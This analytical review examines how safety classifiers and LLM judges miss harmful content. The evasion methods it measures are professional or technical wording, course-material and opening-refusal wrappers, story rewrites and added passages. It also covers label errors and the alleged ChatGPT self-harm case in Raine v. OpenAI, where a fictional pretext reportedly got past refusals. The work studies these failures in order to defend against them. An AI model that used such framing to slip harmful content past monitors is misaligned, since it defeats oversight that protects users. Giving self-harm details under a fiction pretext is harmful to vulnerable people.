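Medicine is the hardest field for WildGuard, Llama Guard 3 and ExpGuard at this limit. WildGuard caught 73% of the harmful medical requests and 84% of the legal ones, while Llama Guard 3 caught 40% and 52%. WildGuard did worse on medical answers. At its default setting, it caught 46% of the harmful ones, compared with 72% in law.

Some guards, including Llama Guard 3, flagged more of the specialist requests after Choi and colleagues disguised them with standard attack techniques, such as ciphers. The researchers suspect that these guards responded to the signs of an attack without detecting the harm in the original request.

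### Unfamiliar terms, missing categories and professional tone

A detector might miss a harmful request in professional language for at least three reasons. It may not have learned what a technical term means, which is Choi and colleagues' main explanation for the misses. Its categories may not cover the harm, such as fraud, in which case it would miss the request in any wording. Or the professional tone itself may lower the harm score, even when the detector has learned the terms and covers the harm. Strictly speaking, only the last is a blind spot for register, though unfamiliar terms have a similar effect in practice.

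The online services may lack a category for these requests, which could explain their near-zero scores at least as well as professional tone could. Perspective looks for toxic and insulting language, which a request for help with tax evasion need not contain. Perspective and OpenAI Moderation also did badly on HarmBench, a test set written mostly in plain language. Each had an F1 of 9.6 there, which corresponds to a recall of about 5% because every request in the set is harmful. On a test set built around sexual content, hate, violence, harassment and self-harm, Perspective scored 70.5 and OpenAI Moderation scored 79.0.

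Those five kinds of harm account for 0.2% of the harmful financial requests in the ExpGuard data, 5% of the legal ones and 25% of the medical ones. Fraud alone makes up 76% of the financial requests. The scores of Azure and ShieldGemma rise in the same order, from finance to law to medicine. In *CourtGuard*, Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026) ran ShieldGemma with four categories: dangerous content, hate, sexual content and harassment. If Choi's team used similar categories, fraud did not clearly fit any of them.

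ShieldGemma's results in finance also make it less likely that unfamiliar terms are the main cause. At its default threshold, it flagged only 1% of the harmful financial requests. When the threshold was low enough to flag 5% of harmless requests, it caught 62% of the harmful ones, more than in medicine or law. Its scores evidently separated many harmful requests from harmless ones, but nearly all of them were below the default threshold. Either a missing category or a professional tone that lowers every score could cause this.

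*Poly-Guard* (2025), a set of tests based on written policies, has similar evidence from the legal profession. One test scores detectors on requests that violate American Bar Association rules, sorted into 12 kinds of risk. The first Llama Guard had an F1 of zero on eight kinds but 50 or more on two others. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail ranged from zero to about 90. If legal language lowered scores in general, it should have affected all 12 kinds. The uneven results look more like gaps in the detectors' coverage, although scores could also vary widely because some kinds have few test items.

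However, gaps in category coverage don't explain all the missed requests. A quarter of the harmful medical requests belong to categories that OpenAI Moderation nominally covers, such as violence and self-harm, yet it flagged only about one harmful medical request in 200. Unfamiliar terms or a professional tone could be responsible. The labelling models may also have applied the "violence" label more broadly than OpenAI does.

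Coverage is also a weaker explanation for the Llama Guard models, because their list of categories, which Suleymanov and colleagues reproduce for Llama Guard 4, includes fraud, money laundering and specialised advice. At its default threshold, Llama Guard 3 missed 2% of the HarmBench requests but 42% of the specialist ones. It also flagged 9.3% of the harmless requests in the specialist test, compared with an average of 5.6% on general test sets. If tone simply lowered all its scores, it should have flagged fewer. The higher rate suggests that it had difficulty telling harmful technical requests from harmless ones, as it would if it often misinterpreted the terms. The comparison is rough, because the test sets differ in much more than vocabulary.

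Another complication is that many of the requests are both technical and indirect, because GPT-4o was instructed to avoid openly harmful words and use subtle technical phrasing in the shorter ones. Karne's experiment suggests that indirectness alone can greatly reduce recall.

Matched pairs could separate these causes, but the ExpGuard data has no equally direct plain-language twin for each request. Each explanation predicts a different result:

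| Cause of the miss | Would the detector flag the plain twin? | Change that should restore detection |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar term | Yes | Supplying a definition of the term |
| Missing category | No | Adding the category to the detector's policy |
| Professional tone | Yes | Keeping the term but using everyday phrasing around it |

### What the specialist training data added

Choi and colleagues retrained ExpGuard without its specialist data. F1 on specialist requests fell from 93.3 to 85.3, while the average on general test sets hardly changed (85.7 to 85.1). F1 on specialist answers fell by only 0.7 points. The retrained model still scored slightly higher than WildGuard on specialist requests.

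Another experiment suggests that WildGuard's lower score on specialist requests comes from its later training rather than a lack of background knowledge. The researchers trained a version of ExpGuard from Mistral-7B-v0.3, the base model WildGuard uses, so both guards started with the same knowledge of medicine, law and finance. This version scored 95.6 on specialist requests, 11 points above WildGuard. A much smaller version, with 1.5 billion parameters, also beat WildGuard, with a score of 89.6.

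It is less clear what the model learned from the specialist training. It may have learned how people can misuse particular terms, or that fraud and unqualified advice count as harmful. It may also have learned a shortcut, because the same generator wrote the specialist requests for training and testing from the same set of sentence templates, and the same three models labelled them. If GPT-4o words its harmful requests differently from its harmless ones, a guard could learn to tell them apart by wording alone. This would raise its test score but help little with requests from real users. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic requests may not capture the variety of real ones.

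### Requests that may not be harmful

The scores also depend on whether the labels are right. Three bank employees, all co-authors of the study, checked the financial test items. Their verdicts on requests closely matched the models', with a Cohen's kappa of 0.89 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). But the annotation screen displayed the models' verdict beside each request, which may have influenced theirs.

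No specialists checked the medical or legal items. Choi and colleagues argue that the close agreement in finance gives confidence in the other two fields, but their own data gives reason to doubt this, at least in medicine. All three labelling models chose the same category for 76% of the financial requests but only 50% of the medical ones. The bank employees also used a legal standard, marking a request unsafe only if it clearly sought illegal conduct or a way around the law. The largest category of medical harm is unqualified professional advice, at 27% of the harmful requests. Asking for such advice is usually legal, so many of these requests would be safe by the bank employees' standard.

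Some published examples are open to dispute. One legal request labelled harmful is for a way to question potential jurors that keeps people with diverse viewpoints off the jury. According to the accompanying explanation, questioning jurors is standard procedure and lawyers do try to select favourable ones, but the stated goal makes this request harmful. Two of the three labelling models classed a question about performing a routine wrist test for carpal tunnel syndrome as unqualified advice. Another example is an answer labelled unsafe although its main recommendation is to consult a criminal defence lawyer.

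Such labels make ordinary detectors look worse and ExpGuard look better. Suppose that 10 of 100 requests labelled harmful are really harmless. A detector that lets those 10 through and catches 76 of the other 90 has a reported recall of 76%, although its true recall is 84%. A guard trained on labels from the same process will tend to flag the 10 harmless requests too, and each one counts as a success. Part of ExpGuard's lead may therefore reflect agreement with the labellers about borderline cases.

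### Harmful answers that people labelled safe

Human annotators can also label harmful answers "safe", as Suleymanov and colleagues found in some HarmBench examples. Their detector, CourtGuard, uses one language model to argue that an answer breaks a written policy, another to defend the answer and a third to decide. The researchers reviewed cases where CourtGuard disagreed with the labels of existing test sets, and changed a label only if all three human auditors agreed with CourtGuard.

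One paper reports that HarmBench's annotators often missed violations presented through professional personas, but it supports this with five examples and no count. Only two clearly involve a claimed profession. In one, a self-described researcher asks about making an illegal drug and receives specific chemical steps. In the other, the user tells the model to act as a journalist, and it invents crimes by a member of Congress. At least one of the other three corrected labels is questionable, since the answer mostly refers the user to the police, the vehicle licensing authority and salvage yards. The examples show that labelling errors can occur alongside professional framing, but not how common such errors are or whether the framing causes them.

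Suleymanov and colleagues caution that a changed label doesn't prove the original wrong. HarmBench counts an attack as successful only if the answer contains an unambiguous instance of the harmful behaviour, whereas their audit also counted answers that enable or encourage harm. They changed 14.7% of the labels in BeaverTails, and their published examples from that dataset are all harmless answers that the annotators had labelled unsafe, such as a description of the foxglove plant.

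Even so, the audit shows how much a recall figure can depend on the labels. Across eight test sets with 1,785 items, the number labelled harmful fell only slightly, from 817 to 799, but WildGuard's misses fell from 96 to 52. This raised its recall from 88% to 93%, although the guard itself had not changed. The recall of gpt-oss-safeguard-20B rose from 68% to 74%. CourtGuard's recall rose from 86% to 93% in its best version, but the audit was bound to favour it because every correction replaced the original label with CourtGuard's verdict. Harmful answers that both CourtGuard and the original annotators missed kept their "safe" labels.

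Human annotators can share a detector's bias, just as labelling models can. Suppose a test set contains 100 harmful answers, 80 in plain language and 20 in professional language. The annotators recognise all the plain ones but only 10 of the professional ones. A detector flags 72 of the plain answers and 5 of the professional ones, all 5 of which the annotators also recognise.

| | Reported recall | True recall |
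|---|---|---|
| Plain language | 72 of 80 (90%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| Professional language | 5 of 10 (50%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| All | 77 of 90 (86%) | 77 of 100 (77%) |

The reported figures understate the blind spot, and testing more detectors on the same answers would not reveal the problem. If a developer improved the detector to catch all 20 professional answers, the test would count the 10 mislabelled ones as false positives.

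## Harmful answers presented as course material

In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) added a fixed sentence or short passage before or after each of 600 existing language model answers, then compared the verdicts of eight safety judges with and without the addition. They left the answers themselves unchanged, which avoided the risk that rewording could have made harmful ones milder. One addition presented harmful answers as material for a university course. With it, the guard model Llama Guard 4 passed about one in eight of the harmful answers it had previously caught.

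### Why the answers stay unchanged

An earlier study of requests from the same group, *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), put 370 harmful requests into four new forms, such as a translation or an indirect question, and counted the requests that drew a harmful answer in at least one form. A language model then checked whether each new version kept the original intent. Leaving out the versions that failed this check lowered the figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro only from 27.8% to 25.9%, so changes in intent explained little of the result. But indirect wording could have misled the checking model too.

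An unchanged answer doesn't need this check. If it explains how to commit fraud, the same explanation is still there below the sentence about coursework. Zhou and colleagues confirmed by computer that all 2,700 combined texts contained the original answer byte for byte.

Two people also reviewed a sample of 145 texts, including 100 for which a judge had changed its verdict. They found the content intact in every text and confirmed that 90 of the 100 changes were errors. The other 10 all involved answers that the source dataset had wrongly labelled as refusals. The 44 sampled cases in which a judge newly passed a harmful answer were therefore all errors. The check was not fully independent, because one reviewer was an author and the other saw only 40 of the texts.

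The design has one gap, because added words can change the effect of the whole text. Step-by-step instructions work equally well under any heading, but a fabricated news story deceives fewer people if a line above it calls it a teaching example. Anyone could delete that line, so there is still good reason for a detector to flag the story.

### Answers, wrappers and judges

The answers came from JailbreakBench, a public collection of attacks on language models. Half were harmful and half were refusals, all written by old models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-7B). Zhou and colleagues call the additions "wrappers". Six wrappers make a harmful answer sound acceptable, and three make a refusal sound dangerous.

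Two of the eight judges were guard models, Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. Three were general chat models (DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen-Plus and Claude Haiku 4.5) given a written grading prompt. GPT-4o-mini served as two judges, once with the same prompt and once with a shorter one. The eighth was a list of refusal phrases, included as a baseline. Every judge except the phrase list saw the original harmful request along with the answer, which should have made the harm easier to recognise.

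### Flip rate and noise floor

The flip rate counts only verdicts that were correct to begin with. Llama Guard 4 flagged 277 of the 300 harmful answers in their original form. With the course wrapper, it passed 34 of those 277, a flip rate of 12.3%.

Some verdicts would change even without a wrapper, because language models can give different outputs for the same text, even at temperature 0, the setting meant to make them as repeatable as possible. Of the 11 judges in Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), three changed between 3.1% and 5.7% of their verdicts from one run to the next. Zhou and colleagues therefore had each judge score every original answer three times, and used how often the three verdicts were not all the same as that judge's noise floor. A flip rate is evidence of an effect only if it is clearly above this floor.

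Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, measured the same kind of noise slightly differently, by counting disagreements between pairs of runs. When one of three verdicts differs, two of the three pairs disagree, so their method gives a figure two thirds as high. It is also closer to a flip rate, which compares two verdicts. The choice of method matters most for DeepSeek, whose noise floor is 4.8% by the first method and 3.2% by the second. DeepSeek's highest flip rate was 3.5%, so neither method gives good evidence that the wrappers affected it.

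### The McNemar test

Flips in one direction can also offset flips in the other. The table shows how Llama Guard 4's verdicts on the 300 harmful answers changed when the course wrapper was added.

| Original verdict | Unsafe with wrapper | Safe with wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 243 | 34 |
| Safe | 1 | 22 |

The McNemar test uses only the 35 verdicts that changed. If the wrapper had no tendency to push verdicts either way, each change would be equally likely to go in either direction, like a coin toss. The test calculates how often 35 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 34 to 1. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, give the formula for the exact version. With n changed verdicts, of which m went in the less common direction, it is

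p = 2 × [ C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,m) ] / 2ⁿ

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Here n is 35 and m is 1, so p = 2 × (1 + 35) / 2³⁵, or about 1 in 480 million. Because Zhou and colleagues tested nine wrappers on each judge, they applied a correction that multiplies the smallest p-value by nine. The result is still far too small to attribute to chance.

The McNemar test doesn't rule out every kind of noise. Suppose the wrapper caused a random tenth of the judge's verdicts to reverse. Since 277 verdicts started as "unsafe" and only 23 as "safe", about 28 would change to "safe" and 2 to "unsafe", and the test would show a strong effect. To check for this, Zhou and colleagues had Llama Guard 4 score the wrapped answers three times. Its verdicts varied on only 0.33% of them, and it rated 11.9% of the answers it had originally flagged as unsafe as safe all three times.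 These errors were consistent, so running the guard again would not have corrected them.

### Results for the seven language-model judges

The table gives flip rates on harmful answers for the two wrappers with the largest effects. The second wrapper puts a refusal before the unchanged harmful answer.

| Judge | Course claim | Opening refusal | Noise floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 12.3% | 8.3% | 0.3% |
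| GPT-4o-mini, longer prompt | 1.0% | 19.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, shorter prompt | 0.0% | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 3.5% | 3.5% | 4.8% |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.3% | 0.3% | 1.5% |

Llama Guard 4's noise floor comes from wrapped answers, because the service that ran it did not allow repeated scoring of the originals.

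Among these judges, the course claim had a clear effect only on Llama Guard 4, whose recall on harmful answers fell from 92% to 81%. The claim barely affected GPT-4o-mini with the longer prompt, but that judge's recall fell from 97% to 78% when the answer opened with a refusal. No wrapper in either direction flipped more than 1.2% of gpt-oss-safeguard's verdicts, which is within its noise.

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) found nearly the opposite pattern with the same kind of experiment. An educational frame flipped 1.5% of correct verdicts by a classifier built for HarmBench, the test set that supplied the answers, but 31%, 60% and 81% of those by three small chat models acting as judges. Together, the two studies show that being purpose-built doesn't predict whether a judge will resist such a frame. The HarmBench classifier had the advantage of a familiar test, while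 Gao's chat models were weak judges even without the frame. Two of them caught less than a fifth of the harmful answers in their original form, so their flip rates are based on only 47 and 16 correct verdicts.

Gao also tested harmless pleasantries placed around the answer, which flipped 18%, 47% and 69% of the chat models' verdicts. The educational frame flipped about 13 percentage points more than the pleasantries did for each model. Much of the frame's apparent effect was therefore sensitivity to any extra text, although the two additions also differed in length and position.

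Longer neutral text can affect guard models too. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) added Wikipedia passages to requests, as a system that looks up information for its users would. When five guards checked answers to these requests, the passages changed an average of 8.4% of their verdicts. The rate was about 15% for gpt-oss-20B, a general model from the family on which OpenAI built gpt-oss-safeguard. A guard that resists nine short wrappers may therefore still miss a harmful answer inside a long, realistic lecture.

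Academic references can also make judges rate an answer as less safe. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant showed judges two versions of the same answer, one of which claimed support from academic research and ended with a fake citation, and asked which was safer. The correct response was a tie. About half of the 11 judges were sensitive to the citation, and all of those rated the version with it as less safe. One of them, Command R, preferred the plain version by a margin of 48 percentage points.

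### Which harms the course claim concealed

The course claim affected some kinds of harm much more than others. The table shows how many of the answers each judge originally caught were flipped by the course claim (Llama Guard 4) or the opening refusal (GPT-4o-mini).

| Category | Llama Guard 4, course claim | GPT-4o-mini, opening refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 14 of 40 (35%) | 7 of 40 (18%) |
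| Disinformation | 6 of 18 (33%) | 13 of 28 (46%) |
| Economic harm | 5 of 33 (15%) | 2 of 33 (6%) |
| Expert advice | 3 of 23 (13%) | 3 of 24 (12%) |
| Sexual content | 3 of 35 (9%) | 15 of 34 (44%) |
| Physical harm | 1 of 32 (3%) | 10 of 34 (29%) |
| Fraud | 1 of 39 (3%) | 6 of 39 (15%) |
| Government decisions | 1 of 40 (2%) | 2 of 40 (5%) |
| Malware and hacking | 0 of 15 | 0 of 17 |
| Harassment | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

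Neither wrapper changed a verdict on malware. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a framing sentence blends into harmful prose but not into harmful code. This is plausible, but the sample is small. If Llama Guard 4's true flip rate on malware were its overall 12.3%, the chance of seeing no flips in 15 answers would still be 14%. The same calculation gives about 2% for GPT-4o-mini, which is stronger evidence that its verdicts flip less often on malware. The lack of flips is also surprising because the claimed course was about security, which fits malware better than it fits the other subjects.

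Borderline cases may explain part of the pattern. Without any wrapper, Llama Guard 4 caught 18 disinformation answers and GPT-4o-mini caught 28, so Llama Guard 4 missed at least 10 that GPT-4o-mini caught. Many of the disinformation answers Llama Guard 4 caught were probably close to its threshold, where a small change could flip the verdict. Borderline cases can't easily explain the flips on privacy, where both judges had caught 40 answers.

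GPT-4o-mini's errors also depended on which model had written the answer. The opening refusal flipped 39% of its verdicts on Vicuna's answers but only 8% on GPT-4's. Such uneven errors could distort comparisons of the models' safety. The wrappers changed the ranking of the four models, but the ranking was already so unstable that Zhou and colleagues could not distinguish these changes from sampling noise.

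### Tone and claimed purpose

Five of the nine wrappers add only commentary, such as a disclaimer, ethical reflections or a closing warning. The other four add a claim that could be false, such as the existence of a course. Across all nine, commentary alone flipped 2.1% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts and 1.7% of Llama Guard 4's. Added claims flipped 6.2% and 5.3%, about three times as many. (These figures and the ones below are for GPT-4o-mini with its longer prompt.)

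The averages include wrappers on refusals, where a flip is a false alarm. On harmful answers alone, the flip rates were 2.5% and 1.9% for commentary and 10.5% and 10.3% for claims. The gap is wider on these answers, where a flip is a missed detection. But only two wrappers on harmful answers added a claim, and the one that worked best on GPT-4o-mini was the opening refusal, which is unrelated to purpose.

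The evidence that tone alone misleads a judge is weaker. The most effective commentary, a passage of ethical reflection, changed 14 of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on harmful answers from "unsafe" to "safe" and 5 the other way. The exact McNemar test gives p = 0.064. Fagerland and colleagues consider that test needlessly strict and recommend a variant called mid-p, which gives 0.041. Neither value is significant after correction for testing nine wrappers. However, GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on the originals of those 14 answers had stayed the same across repeated scoring, so noise is unlikely to explain all of the flips.

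A change of tone can also help a judge detect harm. When a moralising warning followed the harmful answer, Llama Guard 4 caught 16 of the 23 answers it had originally missed and still caught all those it had flagged before. The warning described the content as dangerous, which may have had an effect similar to that of the charged wording in Karne's blunt requests.

Tone and purpose also overlap, since one wrapper classed as commentary is a disclaimer that mentions education. It flipped only 2.2% of Llama Guard 4's verdicts, compared with 12.3% for the course claim, which adds an institution and official approval. These details may have made the course claim more effective, but Zhou and colleagues did not test them separately.

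The experiment also does not fully test academic register, because the body of each answer keeps its original vocabulary. Restyling the whole answer could have a larger effect. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour et al., 2025) found that changing the style of answers could raise a judge's miss rate by up to 24 percentage points.

### Is a false purpose a matter of style?

Saying that an answer belongs to an approved course is a factual claim of a kind that some content policies give weight to, whereas a disclaimer changes how the answer sounds. On this view, the 12.3% measures misplaced trust in such claims more than sensitivity to style.

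Zhou and colleagues count the flips as errors because a judge that scores attacks has to decide whether an answer contains usable harmful content, regardless of why it was written. This argument is convincing for the chat models, which were prompted to decide exactly that, but less so for Llama Guard 4, which applied its built-in policy instead.

Even under a policy that gives weight to purpose, though, the claim was poor evidence because it appeared only at the top of the model's answer. The user's request did not mention a course, and the model had no evidence that the user was teaching an approved class. A guard could reasonably give some weight to a purpose that the user states and the operator can verify, but a model's description of its own answer is not verification. The distinction between an error of style and an error of trust matters mainly for the repair, because a detector can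 learn to ignore tone but must still consider statements of purpose if its policy makes exceptions for some of them.

### Changing the grading instruction

GPT-4o-mini's largest error, caused by opening refusals, was much smaller with the shorter grading prompt. An opening refusal flipped 19.9% of its correct verdicts (58 answers) with the longer prompt, but only 1.7% (5 answers) with the shorter one. The longer prompt already included instructions to judge content rather than tone and to count a refusal followed by usable details as unsafe. The shorter prompt included instructions to ignore tone, disclaimers and framing, and to grade only whether the answer contained specific, usable harmful content.

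The published counts and percentages imply that GPT-4o-mini passed roughly 260 of the 300 unwrapped refusals with either prompt, so the improvement with the shorter prompt did not come from making the judge flag everything.

Since the model and the answers were the same, a lack of knowledge can't explain the errors. GPT-4o-mini could recognise the harm in nearly all of these answers, but with the longer prompt it often gave more weight to the opening refusal. This differs from the case of unfamiliar technical terms. The result also suggests that a general warning about tone is not enough, although the two prompts differ in several ways and the experiment doesn't show which difference mattered.

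One pair of prompts is weak evidence that a particular instruction made the difference, because even prompts with the same meaning can produce different results. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the same answers with 12 prompts that shared one definition of harm. Depending on the prompt, it called between 13.3% and 37.5% of one model's answers harmful. Most of that variation came from copyright cases, which are open to interpretation and are not a category in the wrapper experiment. In every other category, the results differed by at most 5.4 points. The 18-point improvement for GPT-4o-mini is well above that, so chance differences in wording probably don't account for all of it.

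The same fix may not work for other detectors. Llama Guard 4 ran without a written grading prompt, so the experiment did not test whether an instruction would protect it from the course claim. In their study of added documents, She and colleagues told five guards to ignore the documents. When the guards were checking requests, this reduced flipped verdicts in three of the five, but in four, a larger share of the remaining flips turned correct verdicts into wrong ones.

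Instructions also work less well when they conflict with what a judge has learned to treat as harmful. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 judges altered definitions of safety. On one multilingual test set, the new definitions should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts, but the judges changed only about 5%. When the researchers kept the definitions but replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with the neutral labels 1 and 2, the judges adapted more than twice as well. An instruction to look for usable harmful content probably agrees with most judges' training, which may be why it worked so well on GPT-4o-mini. An operator who allows real coursework but not false claims of it needs the judge to make a finer distinction.

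The resistance of gpt-oss-safeguard may come from its training. OpenAI trained the model to reason from whatever written policy it receives (*gpt-oss-safeguard technical report*, 2025). In the wrapper experiment, it received the longer grading prompt as its policy and still made almost none of GPT-4o-mini's errors. It could write up to 4,000 tokens before giving a verdict, while the chat models had only 16. The extra reasoning may have helped, but it wasn't essential, because Claude Haiku 4.5 was just as hard to mislead with the same prompt and the 16-token limit.

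## Harmful answers and requests presented as fiction

Rewriting an answer as a story replaces all of its sentences, which a wrapper leaves unchanged. In 2025, Eiras and colleagues had a language model rewrite 100 existing answers as lists, news reports and stories, then gave every version to four safety judges. The classifier built for HarmBench missed 6 of the 50 harmful answers in their original form and 18 when they were rewritten as stories.

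### The story experiment

The answers came from JailbreakBench, where three people had labelled each one. Eiras and colleagues randomly selected 50 that the majority had labelled harmful and 50 labelled harmless. They had Mistral Nemo rewrite the answers, with instructions to change only the style and keep the original keywords and information. Because a rewrite can make an answer less dangerous, the researchers collected new human labels for the rewritten versions without showing the original ones. The new labels matched the old ones for every list and story and for 99% of the news reports.

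The table converts the published error rates to counts.

| Judge | Missed, original | Missed, list | Missed, news | Missed, story | False alarms, original | False alarms, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 6 | 7 | 12 | 18 | 11 | 7 |
| ShieldGemma | 25 | 24 | 26 | 35 | 5 | 2 |
| WildGuard | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 9 |

As stories, the answers raised the false negative rate of the HarmBench classifier from 0.12 to 0.36, ShieldGemma's from 0.50 to 0.70 and WildGuard's from 0.02 to 0.12. Llama Guard 3 did slightly better on stories, at 0.02 compared with 0.04. (The text of the study puts WildGuard's increase at 0.12, but that is its rate on stories. The increase in the study's own table is 0.10.)

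With only 50 harmful answers, these increases are uncertain. The published totals also don't show which verdicts changed. The HarmBench classifier may have missed 12 new answers and caught none that it had missed before, or it may have missed 18 new ones and caught all 6 of its earlier misses. If b is the number newly missed, c the number newly caught and n the number of answers, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the increase is

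(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n

For the HarmBench classifier, the interval is 12 to 36 percentage points in the first case and 6 to 42 in the second. The exact McNemar test gives p-values of 0.0005 and 0.02, so chance is an unlikely explanation for either result. However, the researchers made 12 comparisons, and the second result would not remain significant after correcting for that. ShieldGemma's interval is 9 to 31 points if as few verdicts as possible changed. It includes zero only if the stories reversed most of its verdicts, in both directions. WildGuard's increase comes from five answers, with a p-value of at least 0.06, and is weak evidence by itself.

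The last two columns show that the three judges that missed more harmful stories also flagged fewer harmless ones, which suggests that narrative lowered their scores for both. WildGuard made 5 more misses and 3 fewer false alarms, so its overall accuracy hardly changed, and a lower threshold might restore much of its recall. The HarmBench classifier made 12 more misses and only 4 fewer false alarms, so it seems to have become worse at telling harmful answers from harmless ones.

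Length may have contributed, since a story is usually longer than a list. In a separate test, Eiras and colleagues left the answers unchanged and added a long harmless passage at the end. The HarmBench classifier's misses doubled to 12, and WildGuard missed all 50 harmful answers. But ShieldGemma's misses fell from 25 to 14, so length probably doesn't explain why it missed more stories. The added passage also read like a refusal, which could itself have caused errors.

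News reports are the closest of the three styles to scholarly writing, because the rewriting model gave them a formal, informational tone. They increased misses noticeably only for the HarmBench classifier, and that increase could be due to chance. A formal tone alone therefore had little effect on three of the four judges, which is consistent with the weak effect of commentary in the fixed-answer experiment.

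Resistance to one kind of framing doesn't guarantee resistance to another. The educational frame in Gao's later experiment hardly affected a classifier built for HarmBench, but here stories flipped at least 12 of its 44 correct verdicts (27%). Stories had little effect on Llama Guard 3, but the course claim affected its successor, Llama Guard 4, more than any other judge.

All four judges date from 2024 or earlier, so their miss rates are a poor guide to current detectors. The fixed-answer experiment used newer judges but added only short frames, which test something different from a complete story.

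### Depicting harm and giving instructions

Fiction is harder to judge than clinical or scholarly writing, because a novelist can show a poisoning without telling readers how to carry one out. Writers depict crime, cruelty and war for good reasons, and many content policies make exceptions for art. The danger usually depends on whether the story contains instructions a reader could use.

A detector can therefore make two opposite mistakes. It can flag a murder scene that would help no one commit murder, or pass a working procedure because a character recites it. Violent vocabulary is a poor guide in both cases, because the murder scene may be full of it and the character may describe each step in calm, technical language.

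Checking fiction for usable instructions doesn't catch every harm. A degrading story about a real person can harm that person without teaching readers anything, and sexual content about children is harmful in itself.

In the story experiment, the human labels show that people still considered the stories harmful, but not how much usable detail the stories kept. In the example that Eiras and colleagues publish, the original answer describes a few well-known methods in general terms and the story turns them into scenes, and neither would help a reader much. HarmBench's standard for a harmful answer is strict, so its classifier might reasonably have judged some stories harmless that the annotators labelled harmful.

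In a stricter experiment, people who know the field would list the steps a reader could follow in each version. The researchers could then report recall separately for stories that give usable instructions and stories that only depict harmful acts.

Detectors that read only the request have less information. A request for a scene about a crime could lead to either kind of story, depending on how the language model writes it, and the detector has to score the request before the answer exists. *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2026) reports that literary form also makes language models more likely to comply with harmful requests. A detector that also checks the answer doesn't have to predict it, but still faces the problem that the story experiment exposed.

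### Requests that a small guard model missed

The small guard model in *GLiGuard* missed some harmful requests set inside long stories or role-play. After reading a selection of its mistakes on five public test sets, the developers concluded that this was the main weakness behind its genuine misses.

The guard failed even though its developers had tried to teach it about such disguises. Besides judging whether a request is safe, the guard can assign it to any of 11 jailbreak strategies. One covers fictional personas and scenarios, and another covers hypothetical and academic framing. GPT-4.1 supplied these labels for the training data, but only for requests already marked unsafe. Every safe request received the label "benign", even if it used role-play.

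This arrangement may explain why the extra labels helped so little. The guard learned to recognise role-play only when it was harmful. If a long narrative hides the harm from the guard's safety check, the check for jailbreak strategies may miss it too.

The developers also tested a rule that flags a request whenever the guard detects any of the strategies. Compared with the safety check alone, the rule raised F1 on HarmBench from 95.8 to 98.5 but lowered F1 from 73.0 to 70.3 on a test set from OpenAI, where the rule produced more false alarms on borderline requests. The guard's default settings already flag any request that falls into a harm category. Adding the rule to those settings lowered the average F1 from 87.7 to 87.3, and the developers left it out. The results cover all 11 strategies together, so the drawbacks of treating fictional framing alone as suspicious could be larger or smaller.

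Some of the apparent misses were probably mistakes in the test sets. One request labelled harmful was for the driver's licence number of Frodo Baggins, a fictional character from *The Lord of the Rings*. All the misses the developers examined from OpenAI's test set were first-person accounts of injuries, accidents or past self-harm. The developers defend the guard's "safe" verdicts on these because the accounts describe events and contain no requests for instructions.

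For a chatbot, however, the label "safe" can be incomplete for a personal account of self-harm, because the account gives a reader nothing to misuse but its writer may need help. A company needs to notice the message and decide how to respond, which may not mean blocking it. The guard also reads each request separately, and the developers note that some requests look harmless without the rest of the conversation. A detector can more easily assess a user's claim to be writing fiction if it can also read what the user said earlier.

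### The allegations in Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide that April. The lawsuit concerns both the use of fiction as a pretext and OpenAI's response to its own detectors. The account below of Adam's conversations with ChatGPT consists of allegations by the family's lawyers.

Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* describes an exchange in which ChatGPT offered Adam help if he was asking about suicide for a piece of writing, and support if he was asking for personal reasons. When he asked for more specific information, the chatbot at first resisted and gave him crisis resources. It answered after he said he was developing a character. The complaint argues that ChatGPT had taught him to get past its safeguards by claiming a creative purpose, and that its offer showed it had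 recognised he might be asking for personal reasons.

The lawyers also allege that OpenAI's moderation system scored his messages and images as he sent them. According to their figures, the system flagged 377 messages for self-harm, of which 181 scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025) gives the same figures from the original complaint, and Fortune (2025) also reported the total of 377. The lawyers say that OpenAI never stopped a conversation in response, although it could do so and already blocked requests for copyrighted text.

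They attribute this to a change in OpenAI's instructions to the model. They allege that ChatGPT originally refused requests about self-harm, but that in May 2024 OpenAI told it to continue such conversations without encouraging or enabling self-harm. They say that in February 2025 the company removed the subject from its list of disallowed content and instead asked the model to take extra care. Jay Edelson, the family's lead lawyer, told TIME that the instructions contradicted each other.

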